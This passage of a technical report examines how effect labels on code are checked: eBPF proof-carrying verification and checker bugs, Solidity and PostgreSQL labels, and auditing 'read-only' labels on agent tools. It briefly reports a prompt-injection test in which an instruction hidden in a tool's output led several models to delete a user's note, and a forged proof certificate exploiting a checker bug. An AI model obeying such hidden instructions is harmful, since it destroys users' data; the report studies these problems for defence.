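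*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, November 2025) proposed adding proofs to the kernel for such cases. In this system, called BCF, when the verifier is about to reject a program, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches the suspicious instruction and the access is unsafe. It sends the formula to a solver outside the kernel. If the solver can prove that the formula is never true, it returns the proof, and the kernel checks the proof and continues. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

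Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the proof checker has about 5,000. Sun reports that 403 of 512 programs the verifier had rejected could now pass. The proofs in the tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker validated the largest in less than about three seconds.

In a first reply, which he said was not a review, the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov (2025) wrote that many of the failures looked similar and asked which specific gaps the verifier had beyond Sun's three examples. The answer matters for judging the proposal because, if the gaps come down to a few common patterns, it might be simpler to add support for those patterns directly to the verifier.

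BCF has the kernel infer what it can and request a proof only for the rest. Other projects shift more of the work to the author's side. Cai and colleagues describe their earlier system, Proof-Carrying BPF, in which the compiler predicts where the verifier will fail and packages the proofs with the program. Wu, Feng and colleagues have programmers annotate their code and verify it outside the kernel, and a lightweight checker checks the resulting bytecode.

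*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a talk proposed for October 2026, describes a prototype in which a certificate supplies the loop invariants. The checker confirms that each invariant is true when the loop starts, remains true after each round and is strong enough to justify every memory access. These are the same kinds of condition as for the note-listing function. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs, but early results suggest that checking works particularly well on larger ones, where the existing verifier has to explore many paths. Such a project can still fail because of proof size. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier attempt called ExoBPF ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

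### Bugs in the proof checker

A recipient who doesn't trust the author has to trust the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker when they tried to describe it mathematically. One bug made the checker accept any equation in certain kinds of proof step without testing it. Legitimate proofs regularly use such steps, which made up 7.2% of all steps in the certificates for BCF's own test programs.

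Another bug involved a rule for comparisons of the form y × a < x × a. The rule holds for ordinary whole numbers but not for a computer's fixed-size ones. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the comparison is false in ordinary arithmetic because 128 is not less than 0. But an 8-bit signed number can't exceed 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128 and the comparison becomes true. BCF's rule did not exclude this case, so an attacker could use the rule to derive a false statement. The proof for the note-listing function also treats i and k as ordinary whole numbers, which is harmless because they never exceed 10.

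In logic, anything follows from a false statement. Cai and colleagues wrote a 13-step certificate that used the faulty rule once and then "proved" whatever formula the kernel required. BCF's checker accepted the certificate for every formula, so an attacker could have used it to load an unsafe program.

They described their replacement checker, Keel, in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the kernel's formula can never be true. They also proved that the C code that runs in the kernel follows this description. Keel rejected the forged certificates, gave the same verdicts as BCF's checker on all 1,588 real program files in the tests, and was 1.3 times as fast. Users still have to trust, among other things, the part of the kernel that writes the formula, the description of computer arithmetic, and the compiler.

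The proof that the C code matches the description is 52,398 lines long. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems, and developed the Lean proofs with two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They did not have to trust these systems to reason correctly, because Lean checks every proof. Anyone who receives a proof-carrying program can likewise check its proof, so an author could have an AI system write the proof without weakening the guarantee.

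AI systems could therefore do much of the work of producing proofs, which Necula and Lee considered the main practical difficulty. The recipient would still have to check that the theorem covers the property they care about. For example, a valid proof that a tool never writes outside its own memory doesn't show what the tool sends over the network.

### Model-carrying code

*Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar et al., 2003) proposes that a program's author supply a model of its security-relevant behaviour instead of a proof. The model describes, for example, which requests the program makes to the operating system, in what order and with what arguments. Authors can produce the model by recording test runs, which is much easier than proving a theorem.

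Before the program runs, the user's computer automatically checks whether the user's policy permits everything the model allows. While the program runs, a monitor compares its requests with the model and intervenes if the program departs from it. If the model passes the check, the monitor keeps the program within the policy, even if the author wrote a false model.

A model is similar to an enforced capability manifest, like those in AgentBound, but it can be more precise because it includes the order of events. Suppose the weather tool may read the user's calendar to find the next destination. A manifest could list calendar and network access. With a model, a user could also verify that the tool never contacts the analytics service after reading the calendar.

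If the tool's author leaves the analytics report out of the model, the monitor will block the report. But test runs may also miss legitimate behaviour. Suppose the weather tool contacts a backup service when its main service is down. If this never happened during the recording, the monitor will stop the tool when the user needs the backup. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every run in advance, but someone has to find the proof first.

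### Effects that the policy leaves out

A proof covers only the properties in its policy. In *KRAKENGUARD*, Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues explain that the eBPF verifier checks that a program is safe to run, but Linux controls what the program may observe only through broad privileges. A malicious process with those privileges can load programs that trace other users' sensitive activity. Better proofs of memory safety would not prevent this, because a program can spy without violating memory safety.

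The weather tool could likewise come with a valid proof that it accesses only permitted memory and still send every city to the analytics company. A stricter policy could allow connections only to the forecast service, and then no valid proof would exist for the current tool. But its author could still have the forecast service forward the data, and the tool's code would not show this.

Writing the policy is also hard. Fink calls it a central design problem for eBPF, because the policy must cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program can call, and developers keep changing both. A policy for agent tools would be even harder to write. Most of these tools are in languages such as Python and JavaScript and rely on outside libraries, so the policy would need rules for what each library function does. If one rule wrongly listed a function as read-only, an author could use it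 to prove a false label.

A formal policy would settle some disputes in advance. For example, it would have to state whether a read-only tool may create a temporary session. The directory would still have to decide which definition of "read-only" serves its users.

### Remote servers and attested execution

The recipient must compute the safety predicate from the code that will run. A kernel can do this because it receives the program as a file. A remote MCP server sends the host no code, so its operator could publish a program with a valid proof and run a different one. This problem doesn't arise for locally installed servers or for skills, including those that carry Metere's evidence.

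Attested execution is a partial answer. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator can't ordinarily read or alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it loads there and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A remote user can verify the signature and check whether the fingerprint matches the fingerprint of a published program.

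The fingerprint identifies the program without showing what it does, so attestation and proofs complement each other. A host could use them together in three steps:

1. It checks the proof for the published program.
2. It checks that the attested fingerprint matches this program.
3. It makes sure that its connection ends inside the protected area, for example by requiring an encryption key that the attestation also covers.

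If all three succeed, the proof applies to the program that answers the host's calls. The operator then can't add the analytics report to the running server without changing the fingerprint, so a directory could detect this kind of server-only change, which the Claude and ChatGPT directories can currently miss.

Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area, which attackers may be able to break. The fingerprint usually covers the program as the processor loaded it. If the program later downloads and runs a script, the fingerprint stays the same, so the policy would have to forbid this or require a check of each script. Every legitimate update also changes the fingerprint and needs a new proof.

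Attestation also covers only the protected area. The weather tool has to send the city to a forecast service, and if that service runs on ordinary computers, the host can't confirm which program receives the city or what that program does with it. Unless every service in the chain offers both attestation and a proof, the user has to accept that the guarantee ends at the first service that doesn't.

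## Solidity and PostgreSQL: effect labels in languages already in use

A compiler can check some labels directly, so the author doesn't need to supply a proof. Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, has two such labels, and Ethereum itself can partly enforce them. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has similar labels for functions but only partly checks them. It relies on these labels when it answers queries, so a false label can produce wrong results.

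### The view and pure labels

Solidity programs are called contracts, and each consists of functions and stored data, called its state. The language's manual (Solidity, 2026) defines two labels for functions. A programmer who marks a function "view" promises that it doesn't modify the state. "Pure" adds the promise that it doesn't read the state either. A function with neither label may do both.

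The manual lists the statements that count as modifying the state:

- writing to a stored variable;
- emitting an event, which adds an entry to a public log;
- creating or destroying a contract;
- sending Ether, Ethereum's currency;
- calling a function that is neither view nor pure;
- making a low-level call, which bypasses the other contract's declared functions;
- using certain machine instructions directly.

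A similar list covers reading, which includes looking up an account's balance or the time of the current block.

The compiler looks for these statements in the function's body and compares what it finds with the label. The source code of Solang, a second Solidity compiler, defines four levels of access, in the order none, read, write and value (receiving Ether). Solang works out the level the body requires and reports an error if the declared level is lower. SkillFortify applies the same test to agent skills.

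The Solidity compiler counts every write, even one in a branch that can never run, so it rejects a few correct labels.

### A forecast function with a false label

The following contract stores a temperature forecast for each city, identified by number. Like the weather tool, it records which city someone asked about.

```
contract Weather {
    mapping(uint => int) temperature;
    uint lastCity;

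    function forecast(uint city) public view returns (int) {
        lastCity = city;
        return temperature[city];
    }
}
```

The label is false because the function writes to lastCity. The compiler reports an error at that line and produces no program. Its response to other versions of the function depends on the label and on whether the author removes that write.

| Label | With the save | Without the save |
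|---|---|---|
| pure | Error | Error |
| view | Error | Accepted |
| none | Accepted | Accepted, with a warning that "view" would fit |

Even without the save, "pure" is still wrong because the function looks up a stored temperature. According to a bug report in Lightrun's *solc 0.4.17 compile errors for pure functions*, the compiler reports that such an expression "(potentially) reads from the environment or state".

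The warning in the last row concerns over-declaration, which the subset test can't detect. The compiler can detect it because it checks the whole function body for every kind of statement that could modify the state. If it finds none, the function doesn't need permission to write. According to the release notes (Solidity, 2017), the compiler will suggest the tightest label.

Sometimes this warning exposes a mistake in the code. In *why is solidity asking me to restrict state modifier function to view*, a developer asks about a function, updateStruct, that was supposed to change a stored record. The function copied the record into temporary memory and changed only the copy, so the compiler suggested "view". The developer's choice of label showed that the function was meant to change the stored record, but the code did not do so. A compiler that inferred every label would have labelled the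 function "view" and given no warning.

### How STATICCALL blocks a write

The compiler's check protects people who compile the code themselves. But contracts often call other people's contracts, and the caller's compiler may have only an interface, which lists the other contract's functions and their labels. The weather contract's author could remove "view" so that the code compiles, then publish an interface that still labels forecast as "view".

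Buterin and Reitwiessner (2017), in *EIP-214*, proposed a new instruction for calling contracts whose behaviour the caller doesn't know. Suppose another developer's contract uses the false interface to request a forecast:

1. The developer's compiler finds the label "view" in the interface and uses the instruction STATICCALL instead of the ordinary CALL.
2. The Ethereum virtual machine, which runs all contracts, turns on a flag called STATIC for the duration of the call.
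3. The forecast function reaches `lastCity = city`, which the author's compiler translated into the instruction SSTORE.
4. Because the flag is on, the virtual machine raises an exception instead of writing. The call fails, and lastCity keeps its old value.

The virtual machine copies the flag to any calls the function makes, so the author can't get around it by moving the write to a second contract. Besides SSTORE, the flag blocks the instructions that write to the log, create or destroy contracts, or send Ether.

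It would also block an analytics report. A contract can't open a network connection, so it would have to leave the report in stored data or in the log. (The analytics company could still learn the city by watching the blockchain, because transactions are public.)

The caller doesn't have to trust the label, because the label only determines which instruction the compiler uses. If an author falsely declares a function "view", it fails for every contract that relies on the declaration, so the author gains nothing by lying. But in an MCP host that skips its prompt for read-only tools, a false label lets a tool write without a prompt. A host could reverse that incentive by running tools labelled read-only without write access.

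### Exceptions and gaps

A Solidity library is shared code that works on the calling contract's own data. Contracts run it with DELEGATECALL rather than STATICCALL, and no instruction combines the two. A view function in a library therefore has no run-time check of its own. According to Solidity's documentation, this is a small risk because the compiler usually has the library's code and can check it. If the calling contract is itself running under STATICCALL, the flag that blocks state changes also applies to the library.

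The virtual machine can enforce only part of "pure" at run time, because it can block writes but not reads. If the interface falsely listed forecast as "pure" and forecast no longer saved the city, STATICCALL would let it read the stored temperature. A caller who expected the same answer every time could get a different one the next day.

STATICCALL also protects only calls between contracts. If a person sends an ordinary transaction to the forecast function, the function can store the city regardless of its published label.

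The list of state-changing operations can also grow. Ethereum later added transient storage, which lasts only until the end of a transaction. The 2026 version of Solidity's *Contracts* manual page lists writing to it as a modification, but a 2024 copy doesn't mention it. Each program that implements the virtual machine has to follow the current list, and the Ethereum Foundation's *EIP-214 STATICCALL* describes tests for this.

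### From "constant" to an enforced label

Early versions of Solidity used the label "constant" for what is now "view", and the compiler didn't check it. According to the August 2017 release notes (Solidity, 2017), interface files would include the labels, so other programs could read them before anyone had verified them. The compiler began checking the labels a month later, in version 0.4.17. At first, a false "pure" label caused an error, but a false "view" label caused only a warning.

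Authors could get around that check by telling the compiler to treat one contract as another type, because the compiler could not confirm that the contract at that address would be of that type. A view function could modify the state this way. Solidity (2018) offered STATICCALL as an experimental option in March 2018 and made it the default in version 0.5.0 that November. The same version turned the warning for "view" into an error and dropped "constant" for functions.

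Some contracts from before these changes are still on the blockchain with false labels. If a newer contract calls an old "constant" function that writes, STATICCALL makes the call fail, even if the write was harmless. The static analyser Slither looks for such functions, as DeepSource's *Constant functions changing the state* describes.

A label can be enforced without a compile-time check. Aztec, a blockchain system with its own contract language, has a view label that its compiler doesn't check, but a function that violates the label fails when it runs. This protects the caller as well as a compile-time check would, but an author who mislabels a function by mistake may not find out until a user hits the error.

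### PostgreSQL's three labels

PostgreSQL users can write their own functions and use them in queries. Each function has one of three labels, which PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* calls "a promise to the optimizer", the part of PostgreSQL that decides how to carry out a query.

| Label | The author's promise | What the planner may do |
|---|---|---|
| VOLATILE (default) | None | Run the function again for every row |
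| STABLE | The function doesn't modify the database, and equal arguments give equal results within one statement | Replace several calls with one |
| IMMUTABLE | The function doesn't modify the database, and equal arguments give equal results forever | Compute the result in advance and reuse it |

As in MCP, the default is the most cautious value. PostgreSQL allows no database commands in STABLE and IMMUTABLE functions except SELECT, which reads data. Before version 8.0, it didn't enforce the ban on modifying data at all.

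PostgreSQL's documentation describes the current restriction on commands as "not a completely bulletproof test", because a STABLE function can call a VOLATILE one that modifies the database. The restriction applies only to commands in the labelled function itself, whereas Ethereum's flag also applies to every function called from it, directly or indirectly.

PostgreSQL checks even less of the promise about results. It lets an IMMUTABLE function read a table, although the function's result may change whenever the table does. The documentation advises against this. It also describes the common mistake of labeling a function IMMUTABLE when its result depends on a setting such as the time zone.

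The promise matters most for indexes. An index is a sorted list of values that lets the database find matching rows without reading the whole table. If the values come from a function, PostgreSQL requires the function to be immutable and reminds authors to label it as such. For most functions, the database then checks only the label.

PostgreSQL can sometimes inspect the body of a function written in SQL. In November 2025, Hubert Depesz Lubaczewski reported that PostgreSQL had built an index on a function labelled VOLATILE. Heikki Linnakangas, a PostgreSQL developer, explained that the check can "see through" such a function and had found nothing in it that could vary. Adding a call to random() would produce an error. This inspection can override an overly cautious label, but it doesn't correct a false IMMUTABLE label.

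### A search that misses a matching row

Even PostgreSQL's own developers have mislabelled functions. *BUG #19644* (放空, August 2026) reported three built-in functions labelled IMMUTABLE although their results depend on a setting. One of them, byteaout, converts raw bytes to text in either "hex" or "escape" format.

In the report's first example, a table has two rows of raw bytes and an index on their text form:

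1. The user selects the hex format, creates the index and adds the rows. PostgreSQL converts each value to text and stores the text in the index.
2. The user switches to the escape format. This doesn't change the table or the index.
3. The user searches for the row whose text is `A\377`. Because of the label, the planner assumes that the texts in the index are still correct. It searches the index and finds no match.
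4. The user turns off index searches and repeats the query. PostgreSQL now converts each row again and finds row 1.

| Row | Text in the index | Text under the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `\x41ff` | `A\377` |
| 2 | `\x42fe` | `B\376` |

The wrong answer comes without an error message. Rebuilding the index corrects it, but only until someone changes the setting again.

The same mistake also stopped rules that protect the data from working. A unique index, which should reject duplicates, accepted two identical values because PostgreSQL had converted them under different settings. In another example, the user couldn't restore a table from its backup, because a stored row violated one of the table's rules under the default setting.

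放空 suggested changing the label to STABLE, which would make PostgreSQL refuse to build such indexes. Tom Lane, a long-time PostgreSQL developer, agreed to the change for the next version but saw no reason to alter released ones. Fujii Masao, another developer, considered such changes unacceptable in released versions and pointed to an earlier report of the same problem. A false label is hard to withdraw once other people's databases depend on it. Lane had also left released versions alone in 2022, when he corrected another built-in function's label in *interval_out() must be marked STABLE, not IMMUTABLE* and called the error "an extremely ancient bug".

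### Labels that later become false

An IMMUTABLE label can also fail when the function's code has no mistake. In *Indexes on expressions that include user-defined functions are not reindexed*, Strikha gives an example in which a function f returned 12 for the input 6 when PostgreSQL built an index on it. After someone redefined the function, f(6) was 18, but a search for rows with f(n) = 12 still returned the row where n was 6. Lane replied that the user had broken the contract by changing the results. Each version of the function could always return the same result for the same input, so a checker that read only the current code would not detect the problem.

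A function's results can change even when nobody edits it. In a discussion of PostgreSQL's policy on IMMUTABLE functions, Jeff Davis (2024) listed causes such as an update to the Unicode standard that changes how functions handle text. An IMMUTABLE function is supposed to return the same results for the same arguments forever, including under future versions of everything it depends on, and no analysis can examine those versions.

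During a 2022 discussion of stricter checks, Peter Geoghegan called immutability "virtually impossible to prove" and left the final responsibility with the function's author. He still saw value in detecting functions labeled immutable that provably aren't, especially when the cause is a common mistake.

### Which agent tools meet the conditions for a full check

A contract can change the state only through a short, fixed list of instructions, and the virtual machine executes all of them, including those in contracts the caller has never seen. A tool can infer a contract's effects from the published compiled code, without the source code. *Interaction-Aware Vulnerability Detection in Smart Contract Bytecodes* (2024) describes a program that infers "view" and "pure" from compiled contracts by looking for instructions such as SSTORE.

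PostgreSQL has the code for most of its functions too, but their results can depend on settings, other tables and the operating system. Any analysis would also have to start from the labels on the built-in functions, which people assigned by hand and sometimes got wrong.

Among agent tools, the closest match is one that the host runs as a WebAssembly program. It can affect the outside world only through functions that the host gives it. If the host gives a "read-only" tool no function that writes or sends data, the label will be true whatever the author intended.

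If the host connects a database tool such as execute_sql through a read-only account, the database will refuse to delete records, whatever query the model writes. The administrator would also have to make sure that the account can't call functions that run with another user's permissions.

Most locally installed servers are ordinary Python or JavaScript programs, whose effects are hard to list from the code. But they can write a file or open a connection only through the operating system, so a sandbox can block those operations much as STATICCALL blocks SSTORE. This works for a label such as "does not change the user's files", but less well for one that covers changes on other computers, which the sandbox can't observe.

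A remote server meets neither condition, since the host doesn't have the server's code and doesn't run it. The host also can't make every service behind the server obey a flag like STATIC attached to its call.

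## Auditing labels compared with inferring them from scratch

For most agent tools, no compiler or virtual machine can determine whether an effect label is correct, so a registry must rely on the author and the analysis, either of which may be wrong. It can keep the author's label and check it against the analysis, or discard the label and publish the inferred effects. The same analyser works for both, so the choice depends on what the author's label adds.

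### What a declaration adds

A declaration gives an analyser one claim to refute. The analyser can disprove "read-only" by finding a single write, whereas listing every effect of a tool requires following each path through the code and identifying each outside call.

Language models also seem to do better when asked to check a specific claim. In the main experiment of *Trusting the Tool*, models looked for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions that came with notes from a static analyser. Some notes falsely claimed that the code contained a safety check. When the notes just accompanied the code, one model, deepseek-chat, disputed these false claims in 28% of its answers, based on a keyword count that probably missed some cases. When asked to check each note in a separate call, the same model rejected 76% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones.

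Inference can replace a hint with two values, such as whether a tool is read-only, because the analyser can start by treating every tool as read-only and check the code for evidence against that. It can't replace more detailed declarations. If the weather tool's author declares contact with the forecast service only, the second address in the code is a violation. Without the declaration, the analyser can report both addresses but not which one should worry the user.

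Authors also know things that the code may not show. *Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies effects "by consequence, not by mechanism". By that standard, sending an email is destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the sender can't take back what people have already seen. In the code, sending an email and saving a draft may look almost the same, since both are requests to the same mail service.

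Whether an action is reversible can also depend on a seller's terms. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, then has to cancel. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A booking tool's code may not mention these refund terms. Even less can be inspected on remote servers, and Afsar found that 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were remote-only on 22 August 2026, up from 42.6% 39 days earlier.

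An analysis can't audit a label that depends on facts it has no access to, such as whether an action can be reversed. A host should accept an author's statement that an action is irreversible, because an author gains little from a false one that makes users see more prompts. A dishonest author would call the action reversible, so the host should require evidence from another source before accepting that label.

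Finally, a declaration makes the author accountable for the label. An author who marks a tool that deletes data as read-only has made a false statement, and a directory can reject the tool or remove its author. If the registry had written the label, the author could truthfully say they never described the tool as safe.

Accountability matters less if the author can return under a new name, or if the protocol defines the declaration as a "hint" that hosts should not trust. Penalties can also encourage over-declaration. When Google penalised only omissions from its privacy labels, some developers declared data they did not collect. Accountability is therefore most useful in a directory that verifies authors' identities and discourages over-declaration.

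### The case for replacing labels

An audit can only check labels that exist. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counted annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%), an even lower share than in the registry samples. Inference from scratch can label every tool whose code it can read, including tools that their authors no longer maintain.

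A directory can require labels, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* says that declaring effects takes little effort, even in its more detailed format, which consists of an effect type, a flag for idempotence and a pattern naming the resources the tool reads and writes. An open registry that can't require labels could have the analysis draft a label for the author to confirm. But authors may not read a draft carefully. When the AgentBound researchers sent developers their drafted manifests, none of those who replied pointed out a missing capability.

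The other argument for replacement, which is harder to answer, is that an audit changes something only when the inferred label differs from the author's. If the registry then uses the inferred label, it could have done so from the start, and if it keeps the author's label, it ran the analysis for nothing.

A third option is to send a tool to a person or a sandbox for a closer look when the author's label and the analysis disagree. A registry can't check every tool this way, but it may be able to check the few on which they disagree. The analysis can then be useful even if it is no more accurate than the author, as long as the two are wrong about different tools.

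### Contract2Tool: inferring contracts without the author's label

*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for replacement. In the study, language models wrote a "contract" for each tool, stating what the tool requires, what it produces and whether its risk is low, medium or high. A filter then used the contracts to show an agent only the tool it needed next.

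The test registry contained 100 invented tools, mainly for calendars, email and files, including decoys that resembled the right tool. Each tool had a correct contract for comparison. The models received different amounts of evidence, from a tool's name alone to its documentation plus execution traces, which record the state before and after a call.

Models made mistakes when they inferred contracts from documentation alone. Several inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the correct tool at 84.1% of 283 steps. This rose to 100% when the model also had traces. Agents completed 98.0% of their tasks using contracts inferred from documentation and traces, compared with 99.0% using the correct contracts and 77.5% when they saw all 100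 tools at once.

These results show that a model can work out how tools fit together, but they are weaker evidence that it can infer effect labels. An "effect" in *Contract2Tool* is a piece of information or a state that a later tool can use, so even a read-only search has effects. The risk level is closer to a label such as "destructive". On average, the models inferred it with 63% accuracy from the tool's name alone and 67% with documentation, although documentation made their lists of requirements almost perfect.

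The setting was also much easier than a real registry. The tools only simulated their actions, and no author had a reason to lie. Most traces came from successful runs of prepared tasks, so they wouldn't reveal a deletion that happens once a month.

Contract2Tool also depends on tool authors, who write the names, descriptions and documentation that it uses as evidence. If an author omits an effect and the traces don't show it, the inferred contract will omit it too. Suresh Babu and Iyer want people to be able to review the contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things. They describe learned contracts as a layer for generating and monitoring labels "rather than an unchecked replacement for safety review".

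### A calculation with assumed rates

All the rates in this example are assumptions. A registry lists 10,000 tools, of which 3,000 write (writers) and 7,000 only read (readers). Authors label 5% of the writers read-only and 10% of the readers as writing. The analysis misses 10% of the writers and wrongly flags 8% of the readers. If the authors and the analysis make their errors independently, the tools fall into four groups.

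| Author declares | Analysis infers | Tools | Real writers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read-only | 5,811 | 15 |
| Read-only | Writes | 639 | 135 |
| Writes | Read-only | 929 | 285 |
| Writes | Writes | 2,621 | 2,565 |

The host skips its prompt for any tool it considers read-only. The result depends on whose word it takes.

| Rule for skipping the prompt | Writers that run unprompted | Readers that cause prompts |
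|---|---|---|
| The label says read-only | 150 | 700 |
| The analysis says read-only | 300 | 560 |
| Both say read-only | 15 | 1,204 |
| Both say read-only, or a reviewer clears the tool | 15 | 700 |

For the last rule, people review the 639 tools that authors declared read-only but the analysis flagged. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they find 135 tools that do write and clear the other 504. This would take 213 hours at 20 minutes per tool, about what the AgentBound researchers spent on each manifest.

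In this example, the analysis misses twice as many tools that write as the authors mislabel, so replacing the authors' labels with its own would double the number of tools that write without a prompt. Used as an audit, it still catches 90% of the authors' false read-only labels. An analysis can therefore be useful for challenging labels even when it isn't accurate enough to write them.

An audit under the "both" rule also can't let more writers through than the labels alone, however bad the analysis is. If a registry used an analysis as weak as the rule-based extractor that missed 83% of destructive tools, it would let 2,490 of the 3,000 writers run unprompted when used alone, but at most 150 when used as an audit, though the audit might cause many more prompts.

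Without reviewers, the "both" rule prompts for 135 more writers but also for 504 more readers, almost four for each extra writer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a writer can do without a prompt. Yao and colleagues hid an instruction to delete a second note in the output of a harmless tool and tested five inexpensive models with no approval step that could stop them. One model never obeyed, but the other four deleted the note in 479 of their 960 runs.

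The assumed rates may make the analysis look more accurate than it is. DCIChecker misses about 17% of inconsistent tools after reweighting. At that rate, there would be 510 unprompted writers under the analysis alone and about 26 under the "both" rule. The share of writers is also uncertain. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a study by Stein in which tools that modify outside environments rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Those percentages measure use rather than the number of tools, but if 65% of the tools were writers, every count of writers in the example would more than double.

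Missing labels affect the comparison more. Suppose half the tools of each kind have no labels and the host prompts for all of them, as the protocol's defaults imply. The audit with review then lets only about 8 writers run unprompted, but 3,850 readers cause needless prompts. If the registry instead uses the analysis to label the unlabelled tools, needless prompts fall to 630, but the number of unprompted writers rises to about 158. The case for replacing declared labels with inferred ones is therefore strongest for tools that have no labels, although even for those tools inference is less safe than prompting every time.

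### When author and analysis make the same mistakes

The figure of 15 assumes that the analysis's errors are independent of the authors' errors. If the analysis misses every writer that authors mislabel, all 150 would still run unprompted. Reviewers would examine 504 flagged tools and find no writers, and the audit would not improve safety.

Tool authors can revise their code until the registry's analyser passes it, so a 10% miss rate measured on ordinary tools won't apply. If authors do this for 50 of 150 mislabelled tools and the analyser still catches 90% of the other 100, 60 go undetected. Those 60 include all the deliberately mislabelled tools, which are probably the most harmful.

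It can also happen when a language model writes the label and a similar model audits it. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent to write a tool and set its hints. If the agent doesn't count opening a session as a change, an auditor built on the same model may well not count it either.

Honest authors and ordinary analysers can also miss the same effects. Some app developers left data off their privacy labels because a third-party library collected it, and DCIChecker doesn't read the code of third-party libraries. If tool authors reason as those developers did, they and an analyser like DCIChecker will both tend to miss an upload inside a library.

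Reading the label can even lead an auditor to repeat the author's mistake. In *Trusting the Tool*, false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check that was reported missing and found it. A read-only hint is an assurance, so a model that sees it may stop looking for writes.

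The remedy is to analyse the code without the label first, then have an ordinary program compare the inferred effects with the label. A separate model call can then try to refute the label. In a test on new functions, adding such a call raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Adding instructions to be sceptical to the prompt that contained the notes did not reliably help.

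### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

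For a yes-or-no label, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the question becomes how often they are wrong about the same tool. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

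With the example's rates of 5% and 10%, this comes to 0.005 + 0.0654ρ. Multiplying by 3,000 writers gives 15 + 196ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Mislabelled writers that the analysis also misses | Writers that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 135 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 86 |
| 0.391 | 92 | 58 |
| 0.69 (the maximum at these rates) | 150 | 0 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the 0.25 when pairs of models judged the same false claims. The 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli calculates that the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

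Choosing an auditor from another company may not help much. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' answers, that share rose slightly. The models' error rates were higher than those in the example, so chance alone produced much of the overlap. At the example's rates of 5% and 10%, correlation matters more, accounting for 49 of the 64 shared misses when ρ = 0.25. As authors and analysers make fewer errors, correlation therefore accounts for a larger share of the misses they have in common.

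A second opinion can still be useful when it shares some errors with the first. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, groups of three programs that voted by majority failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program.

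Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. "Destructive" is similarly ambiguous, so two models could both mislabel a tool because they read the same vague definition. In that case, a clearer definition would help more than a different auditor.

A model can also find many of its own errors when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models recognised 70 of 89 pieces of vulnerable code that they had written themselves. If an auditor likewise missed 21% of the mislabelled writers, 32 of the 150 would get through. All 89 pieces were vulnerable, however, so the result doesn't show how often the models would flag safe code.

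*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the material with reviews by other models, using 30 AI-written programs and documents with 150 planted errors. One review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so that model's ability may explain the gain just as well as its independence does.

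None of these experiments used effect labels, so nobody knows which row of the table describes a real registry. An operator could find out by having people read a random sample of the tools that are read-only according to both the author's label and the analysis. In a sample of 300, they would find on average about 1 tool that writes if the errors were independent, 3 if the correlation were 0.25, and 8 if the analysis missed every tool the authors mislabelled.

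Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial test that needs no human answers. Applied to labels, the test would involve giving both models two opposite statements, "this tool modifies something" and "this tool modifies nothing". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models confidently accept only the false statement. It also needs a definition of "modifies" under which exactly one statement is true.

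A sandbox run or conventional static analysis is a better check on a model-written label than a second language model, because it is likely to fail for different reasons than the model that wrote the label. An author who has studied either method may still be able to evade it.

### What to do when declaration and analysis disagree

Until someone resolves a disagreement, the host should act on D ∪ E, the declared and inferred effects together, so that it prompts the user if either set includes a write. Resolving an effect that is declared but not inferred takes different evidence from resolving one that is inferred but not declared.

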